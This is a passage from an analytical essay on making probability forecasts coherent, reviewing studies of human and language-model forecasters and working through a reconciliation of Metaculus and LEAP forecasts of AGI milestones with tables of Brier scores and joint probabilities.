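People often contradict themselves when they judge the probabilities of combined events. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (2001), Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates for the probabilities of simple weather events and of compound ones, such as two kinds of weather occurring together. None of the students gave coherent answers, but the researchers found coherent probabilities close to each student's answers.

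Predd and colleagues measured accuracy on the same five sets of forecasts they used to test their fast repair algorithm. The forecasters were students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each person judged 10 basic events and 24 compound ones of the form "X and Y" or "X or Y", sometimes with Y negated. The researchers chose each person's events at random, so most people gave no forecast for many of the events that others judged.

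The next table gives average Brier scores. "Own forecasts repaired" removes the contradictions within each person's forecasts separately. "Averaged" replaces each forecast with the panel's mean for that event. The last column repairs the whole panel's forecasts together.

| Topic | People | Original | Own forecasts repaired | Averaged | Panel repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
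| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houses and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Making individuals' forecasts coherent lowered their scores by 9% to 19% (lower is better). The theorem guarantees that these scores fall, so only the size of the drop is informative. Making the panel's forecasts coherent improved on plain averaging by 3% to 14%, and by at least 6% in three of the five collections.

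These gains are much larger than the 1% in the example with B and C, probably because people judged so many compound events. With 24 compound events built from 10 or more basic ones, each forecast can conflict with several others. A typical AI survey asks about a few milestones with little overlap, so people have fewer chances to contradict themselves and making their forecasts coherent corrects less.

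Predd and colleagues also measured how much higher the average forecast probability was for events that happened than for events that did not. A larger difference is better. Repairing people's own forecasts increased it in all five collections, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for houses and pollution. The theorem does not guarantee this improvement, so it is better evidence that repairs help. In four of the five collections, repairing the whole panel together gave a smaller difference than repairing each person's forecasts separately.

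Even so, removing contradictions can't add knowledge that nobody on the panel has, and some of the repaired forecasts were poor. Answering 0.5 to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. The business students' stock forecasts scored worse than that, both before and after they were repaired individually. The panel's repaired forecasts scored 0.245, which is barely better.

### Giving coherent people more weight

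Contradictions may also indicate whose forecasts to trust. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues tested this idea on nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 American presidential election, from about 16,000 people who gave roughly 30 each. Their algorithm adjusts all the estimates together to make them coherent, but gives more weight to people who seem more credible, judged partly by how coherent their original estimates were. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than the unweighted one and took about as long to compute.

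*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) describes a method that collects several related probabilities from each forecaster, uses them to adjust that person's main forecast, and gives more weight to forecasters whose probabilities are more coherent. A panel on AI could ask each member for the probabilities of milestone B, of "B and A", and of "B without A". Members whose last two answers add up to the first would get more weight.

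According to *How generalizable is good judgment*, weighting forecasts by their coherence has made combined forecasts more than 30% more accurate than a simple mean. It cites four studies from 2008 to 2013, including those by Wang and by Predd. But it also reports that most research has found only a loose link between coherence and accuracy, so the large gains may depend on the task.

Weighting by coherence can work for two reasons. In some tasks, such as working out what a medical test result means, getting the right answer is mostly a matter of following the rules of probability. In others, coherence is only a sign that a person is careful or well informed. Forecasts of AI milestones are mostly of the second kind, so the weights help only if people who handle probabilities well also know more about AI. An engineer who has trained large models may know a great deal about their progress but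 be careless with conjunctions, while an experienced forecaster may handle conjunctions well but know little about AI. We can't tell from the election study which of them to trust on AI.

Weighting panelists strongly by coherence also favours a panelist who gives every milestone a probability of zero, since those forecasts are consistent with each other. A moderate weighting limits that panelist's influence.

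### Experiments with language models

Language models are convenient for studying coherence because they can answer thousands of related questions. Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on questions with known answers, 242 from Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold and 1,000 generated from news articles. They created related questions and used ten coherence checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

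Models that contradicted themselves less also had better Brier scores. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Inconsistency between a model's conditional forecasts and its other forecasts was the most informative, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. Inconsistency on negations predicted the Brier score much less reliably. On the questions from news articles, models that handled negation better had slightly worse Brier scores.

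The correlations do not show that consistency improves accuracy, because more capable models are likely to be better at both. Error rates on a test of college-level knowledge also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.38 for the news questions and 0.55 for the others. The figures are imprecise because each comparison included only about 14 forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. For each question, their program asked GPT-4o mini that question and a related one, adjusted the two answers to make them consistent, and used the adjusted answer to the original question as its forecast. This reduced the contradictions it targeted but did not reliably reduce other kinds or improve accuracy.

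That result is compatible with the theorem because the theorem covers the original and related questions together, while the experiment scored only the original. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.5 but gives 0.6 when the question is paraphrased. Averaging the two makes the answer about B more accurate if B happens and less accurate if it doesn't. If the two answers' errors were independent, averaging would still help in the long run. But both answers came from the same model, so they probably share many errors.

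Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. They gave 15 models a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked separately about all 14 combinations of one, two or three ranges. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.400 and 0.383 but gave the two together 0.817, which is 0.033 more than their sum. A bettor who splits the stake equally among three bets can guarantee a third of that, or 0.011 per unit staked.

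The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their Brier scores.)

The theorem helps explain why large contradictions go with small differences in accuracy. A guaranteed profit of 0.2 means that at least one forecast must change by at least 0.2 to make the set coherent. The total Brier score then falls by at least 0.2² = 0.04, or only about 0.003 per event across the 14 events. Measuring incoherence can therefore distinguish forecasters whose accuracy is hard to tell apart, but a large difference in coherence need not mean a large difference in accuracy.

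Three of Andrews and Sarkar's other results bear on how to question forecasters. All three come from GPT-OSS-120B:

- Asking about two stocks together made the forecasts less coherent than asking about each stock separately.
- Asking all 14 questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence.
- Asking about a single day two, five or ten years ahead produced guaranteed profits of 0.007 to 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day. The long-range questions also had more complicated wording, which may account for part of the difference.

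If people behave like the model, asking panels about related AI milestones together would make their forecasts more coherent, which is another reason to do it. But Andrews and Sarkar do not report whether asking all the questions at once made the model's forecasts more accurate.

### Repairing numbers or rereading the reasons

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to make a language model's forecasts consistent. They had GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answer 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on data such as economic statistics. For each question, another model wrote related ones: its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, or a series in which each event implies the next. Each group had about seven questions.

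The researchers then trained a small model on earlier questions with known outcomes. Its input was all the forecasts in a group and GPT-5.1's reasons for them, and its output was a new set of probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table shows how much each method changed the Brier score and the two main kinds of contradiction, which are probabilities that should add up to 1 but don't, and events given a lower probability than another event that implies them.

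| Method | Brier score | Wrong sums | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection to the closest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
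| Trained model with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Removing every contradiction was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better score. Projection removed them all and made the forecasts slightly more accurate. GPT-5.1 also removed them all when told to reconcile its own forecasts, but the forecasts became less accurate. The trained model was the most accurate of the main methods, even though it left some contradictions in place.

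The last three rows suggest that the trained model's gains came mostly from reading the evidence behind the forecasts, and that the logical links between questions added little to accuracy. Without GPT-5.1's reasons, the improvement shrank to about that of projection. Removing the reward for consistency changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which is well within chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question also made no significant difference. Even the simple average of ten forecasts was not significantly worse than the trained model.

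The Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions, so the theorem did not guarantee that projection would improve them. The forecasts on the related questions may also have been less accurate. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their negations, although a coherent forecaster would get the same score on both. Projection weights the two versions equally, so it moves the better forecast as far as the worse one.

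For AI milestones, the experiment supports asking why forecasts conflict before adjusting them. Many panels and tournaments collect forecasters' written reasons. If the people who forecast C used more recent benchmark results than those who forecast B, an analyst would have reason to move the forecast for B further than the one for C. Projection can use this information only if the analyst turns it into weights.

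### Scoring the dependence

The scores reported so far don't test whether the dependence in a fitted joint distribution is right. Separate scores for A and B depend only on the marginals (see the sixth section), so testing the dependence requires scoring the joint forecast on the combination of outcomes that occurs.

The logarithmic score of a joint forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the combination of outcomes that occurred, so lower is better. The next table shows this score for three joint distributions with P(A) = 0.6 and P(B) = 0.3: one where A and B are independent, one with an odds ratio of 6, and one where B never happens without A.

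| By the end of 2030 | Brier scores for A and B added, all three | Log score, independent | Log score, odds ratio 6 | Log score, B only with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.65 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Only A happens | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Only B happens | 0.85 | 2.12 | 3.12 | infinite |
| Neither happens | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.03 | 0.92 |

Unlike the added Brier scores, the joint scores distinguish the three forecasts, and they penalise the unwarranted zero that some repairs produce.

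Predd and colleagues came closest to such a test, because most of the events they scored were compound, and a forecast of "X and Y" depends on how X and Y are related. But they averaged the scores of basic and compound events together, so we cannot tell from their results whether the repairs improved the dependence or only the marginals. Andrews and Sarkar collected forecasts for all 16 combinations of two stocks' returns on the same day, and the actual returns are known. The Brier scores they report are for single stocks, but a joint score could be calculated from the same data. The hospital study in the third section compared whole joint distributions with the truth, but those distributions were built from patient records, not from anyone's forecasts.

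It takes many outcomes for a joint score to show which forecast is better. If the odds ratio of 6 is correct, the forecast that assumes it beats the independent forecast by an average of 0.063 per pair of milestones. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.33, so it would take about 108 independent pairs for the average advantage to reach two standard errors. Scoring only "A and B" with the Brier score would take about 530 pairs, because that score doesn't measure how the remaining probability is divided among the other three combinations.

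AI milestones will not provide 108 independent pairs soon. Ten milestones form 45 pairs, but if all ten share a deadline, a single fast or slow period of progress affects every pair. Organisers could collect evidence sooner by asking short-range questions every quarter, such as whether two benchmark scores will each pass a threshold in the next three months. But dependence over three months may differ from dependence over ten years. A sudden advance could raise both benchmark scores in the same quarter, while an obstacle that takes years to overcome, such as a shortage of electricity, would hardly show up in quarterly results.

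## A worked reconciliation of published AI forecasts

Analysts will have to wait years to check a joint forecast of AI milestones against outcomes. Until then, they can at least show how much of the result comes from the published forecasts and how much from their own choices in combining them. Two Metaculus questions and one from the LEAP expert panel are enough to illustrate this.

### The published figures

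In October 2026 Metaculus had not yet marked its questions on weakly general AI and general AI as resolved. About 1,800 people had forecast the first date and about 1,900 the second. The third question, which the Forecasting Research Institute put to its LEAP panel in April and May 2026, is whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they will do so before 2100. Panelists also gave the year they would expect this, if it happens. The Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* says the next two waves were about risks and benefits, so this section uses the spring figures.

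| Forecast | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| LEAP experts, most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

Every number from here on for which no source is named is the author's own arithmetic or assumption.

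The Metaculus dates are recent and unstable. In June 2026 the Metaculus medians were 23 June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. The second date moved forward by more than two years in about four months. The two medians are now 38 months apart, but the forecast wait from weak AGI to superintelligence is only 28.1 months, so the mismatch described in the first section is smaller but remains.

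The first row puts a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI before 23 September 2026, even though that date had already passed. This may not be a mistake, because under the rules in an earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the answer is the date when developers or others first publicly described the system, even if the judges accept it only later. Some forecasters may think such a system already exists, and others may have left old forecasts in place. An analyst who is sure no qualifying system existed by that date should remove this quarter and rescale the rest, which lowers the probability of weakly general AI by 3 September 2027 from 0.50 to 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. The calculations below keep the published 0.50.

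### Two medians from Metaculus

The two medians define two milestones, each with a probability of 0.5:

- W: the first weakly general AI arrives by 3 September 2027.
- G: the first general AI arrives by 8 November 2030.

The Fréchet bounds allow x = P(W and G) to be anything from 0 to 0.5, so P(G | W) = x/0.5 can be anything from 0 to 1. Independence gives P(G | W) = 0.5. If the analyst uses the odds ratio of 6 from the experts' seed in the second section, then x²/(0.5 − x)² must equal 6, which gives x = 0.355 and P(G | W) = 0.71.

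The definitions could narrow this range. If any general AI also counts as weakly general, G implies that weakly general AI has arrived by November 2030, but not necessarily by September 2027. The analyst therefore needs a probability for weakly general AI by November 2030. It must be above 0.75, the probability for November 2029, and a lognormal curve through the median and the upper quartile puts it at about 0.80. W and G each require weakly general AI by November 2030, so the probability that both occur is at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2.

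| P(G given W) | No logical link | General AI implies weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0.40 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Odds ratio of 6 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Highest possible | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the odds ratio applies among the futures where weakly general AI arrives by November 2030. If both milestones had a November 2030 deadline, the implication would fix the whole table at 0.50 for both, 0.30 for weakly general AI alone and 0.20 for neither, regardless of the seed.

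It is plausible, but not certain, that any system that meets the criteria for general AI also meets those for weakly general AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria from Metaculus, requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. That is harder than the Turing test for weakly general AI. But the older text of the weakly general question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data and requires the system to learn an Atari game in under 100 hours of play. A system trained on much of the web might pass every test for general AI and still break the limit on SAT exams. The joint forecast should therefore give "general AI without weakly general AI" a small positive probability instead of zero.

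### Adding the expert panel

LEAP's 80% is the probability that agreement comes before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. Multiplying gives

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

for agreement by the end of 2050. The same step gives 0.20 by 2039 and 0.60 by 2065. The superforecasters also have a median of 80%, but their median year is 2047, so they reach 0.40 three years earlier.

Multiplying these figures gives only an approximation, because the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 for agreement before 2100. Their probabilities for 2050, given agreement, are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, but we don't know who gave which. If the experts rank in the same order on both questions, the median of the three products is 0.40. Other pairings give medians from 0.20 to 0.475. The Institute could calculate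 the right figure from individual answers by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

If LEAP and Metaculus mean the same event, their forecasts contradict each other. Metaculus gives it a probability of 0.50 by November 2030, while LEAP gives it only 0.40 by the end of 2050, twenty years later. The conflict is larger than this 0.10 difference, because Metaculus gives 0.75 by October 2036 and LEAP gives 0.20 three years after that.

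### If both sources mean the same event

People who compare timelines often treat different definitions as the same. FutureSearch, for example, plots several forecasters' dates under a single "overlapping" definition of AGI and admits that this definition doesn't quite fit some of the forecasts.

The smallest repair of Metaculus's 0.50 and LEAP's 0.40 moves both to 0.45. Both become 0.475 if Metaculus gets three times the weight and 0.425 if LEAP does, so the weights seem to make little difference. All three versions give AGI the same probability by 2030 as by 2050. Like the repairs in the fourth section, they therefore rule out an outcome that neither source considers impossible, in this case AGI arriving between 2030 and 2050.

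It is better to compare the sources at the same deadline first. LEAP published no forecast for November 2030, so one has to be estimated. The probability by that date is about 0.07 if LEAP's 0.20 for 2039 is spread evenly over the years since the survey, and about 0.02 on a lognormal curve through its lower quartile and median. A value of 0.05 is a reasonable compromise. For the end of 2050, a similar curve gives about 0.90 for Metaculus. Each deadline now has two forecasts of the same event, so a least-squares repair is their weighted average.

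| Weight on Metaculus and on LEAP | AGI by 8 November 2030 | AGI by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.388 | 0.775 |
| Equal | 0.275 | 0.650 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.163 | 0.525 |

The weights now matter a great deal, and the equal-weight repair has to move each source by 0.225 for 2030. (The third decimal is there so that readers can check the arithmetic.)

There are arguments for giving either LEAP or Metaculus more weight. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career-advice organisation, notes that Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. LEAP's organisers, by contrast, choose whom to invite. But the Metaculus figures are about five months newer, and LEAP's experts may have been too cautious about the near future. The survey asked about a measure by METR, a research organisation, of the longest software tasks AI can complete at a given success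 rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. That is a reason to trust the panel less for 2030, but it is little evidence about the panel's accuracy for 2050.

The method of averaging also matters. In an update to Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts, Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast and combined the curves by taking the geometric mean of their odds. With equal weights, this method combines probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05 into 0.19, while the arithmetic mean gives 0.275.

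### If LEAP's definition is stricter

The two questions describe different systems. LEAP requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It can cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Most panelists must then agree that such a system exists, which could take time. Metaculus uses a list of tests. 80,000 Hours observes that a system could pass them and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the tests requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas.

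Let L be the milestone "most LEAP panelists agree by the end of 2050 that AGI exists". As separate milestones, G and L can keep their published probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40. These happen to be the marginals of the experts' seed in the second section, so an odds ratio of 6 produces the same table:

- both: 0.30
- only G: 0.20
- only L: 0.10
- neither: 0.40

P(L | G) is then 0.60. Independence would make it 0.40, and the marginals alone allow anything from 0 to 0.80.

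The definitions don't supply a strict implication here either. The Metaculus tests include assembling a model car, and 80,000 Hours notes that robotics is lagging. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, so its AGI could arrive first. If the analyst assumes that L requires general AI in the Metaculus sense by the same deadline, the forecasts are still compatible, since 0.40 is well below the 0.90 for general AI by 2050. But this leaves a probability of 0.50 that a system passes the Metaculus tests by 2050 and most panelists still don't accept that AGI exists. That is a large probability to attribute to differences in wording, since such a system could assemble a model car, write software and pass for a person for two hours.

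Earlier forecasts also suggest that wording is only part of the explanation, since two groups using the same definition disagreed by decades. 80,000 Hours reports that 33 superforecasters answered a question with the Metaculus definition in 2022 and gave a median 25% chance by 2048. The Metaculus median in the forum post that opened the first section, probably from about the same time, was January 2031.

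The truth probably lies between the two readings. Suppose half of the difference for November 2030 comes from the definition. LEAP's experts would then give a 0.275 probability of general AI as Metaculus defines it by that date, and averaging this equally with Metaculus's 0.50 gives 0.388. An analyst who attributes none of the difference to the definition and gives Metaculus three times LEAP's weight gets the same number, so readers who see only the result can't tell which judgement produced it.

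### How far each choice moves the result

A planner may want the probability that weakly general AI arrives by 3 September 2027 and AGI by 8 November 2030. The next table gives this probability, calculated by IPF from three seeds with P(W) fixed at 0.50. The calculation omits the implication between the two Metaculus definitions. The first and last rows use only one of the definitions, treated as separate from the other.

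| Meaning of "AGI" and weights | P(AGI by 8 November 2030) | Both, odds ratio 1 | Both, odds ratio 6 | Both, odds ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus definition only | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.355 | 0.409 |
| Same event, 3 to 1 for Metaculus | 0.388 | 0.194 | 0.292 | 0.340 |
| Same event, equal weights | 0.275 | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.251 |
| Same event, 3 to 1 for LEAP | 0.163 | 0.081 | 0.134 | 0.152 |
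| LEAP definition only | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.047 |

From the middle of the table, changing the seed moves the result between 0.138 and 0.251, a range of 0.11. Changing the weights moves it between 0.134 and 0.292, a range of 0.16. Changing the definition moves it between 0.042 and 0.355, a range of 0.31. The analyst should therefore work on the wording of the questions before refining the odds ratio.

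This order depends on what the planner asks. Suppose September 2027 passes without a weakly general AI, and she wants to know how likely AGI by November 2030 still is. With equal weights, the answer is 0.275 under independence, 0.11 with an odds ratio of 6 and 0.05 with an odds ratio of 20. Changing the seed now moves the answer by up to 0.23, compared with 0.13 for the weights and 0.27 for the definition. The table may also understate the seed's importance, because the choice of odds ratios from 1 to 20 is itself a judgement. With equal weights, the marginals alone would allow any probability from 0 to 0.275 that both milestones occur.

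Smaller decisions about the inputs also change the result. If the analyst discards the quarter of the weakly general forecast's probability that lies in the past, the central figure falls from 0.218 to 0.173. If she uses Metaculus's June figures for general AI, which are closer in time to the LEAP survey, the Metaculus probability by November 2030 falls from 0.50 to about 0.35, and the equal-weight average falls from 0.275 to about 0.20. The June figures still contradict LEAP, because their median of February 2033 is far earlier than 2050.

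### What a published joint forecast should report

Someone who reads only "22% for both milestones" can't reconstruct any of this. A published joint forecast should therefore include:

- The exact wording, source and date of every input, and who answered. Summaries aren't enough. A note in the Forecasting Research Institute's own account describes LEAP's standard as beating the top human performance, while the main text describes it as beating a 90th-percentile professional.
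- The statistic behind each number. Manifold shows an expected year of 2036 for general AI under the same criteria as Metaculus, but that is a mean, not a median.
- Any condition attached to a forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such dates can't be entered beside unconditional ones. (Its authors also assign explicit weights to the three methods they combine, which is good practice.)
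- Every value that the analyst interpolated or assumed, such as the 0.05 for LEAP.
- The logical links between milestones and the reasons for believing them.
- The weights, and how far each input moved.
- The seed, and the result for a range of other seeds.

For the equal-weight version, the record of adjustments is short.

| Input | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI by 3 September 2027 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
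| Metaculus, general AI by 8 November 2030 | 0.500 | 0.275 | −0.225 |
| LEAP, AGI by 8 November 2030 (interpolated) | 0.050 | 0.275 | +0.225 |

The probability of reaching both milestones would be 0.22 with an odds ratio of 6. It would range from 0.14 to 0.25 for odds ratios from 1 to 20, and from 0.03 to 0.41 if the definition and the weights also varied.
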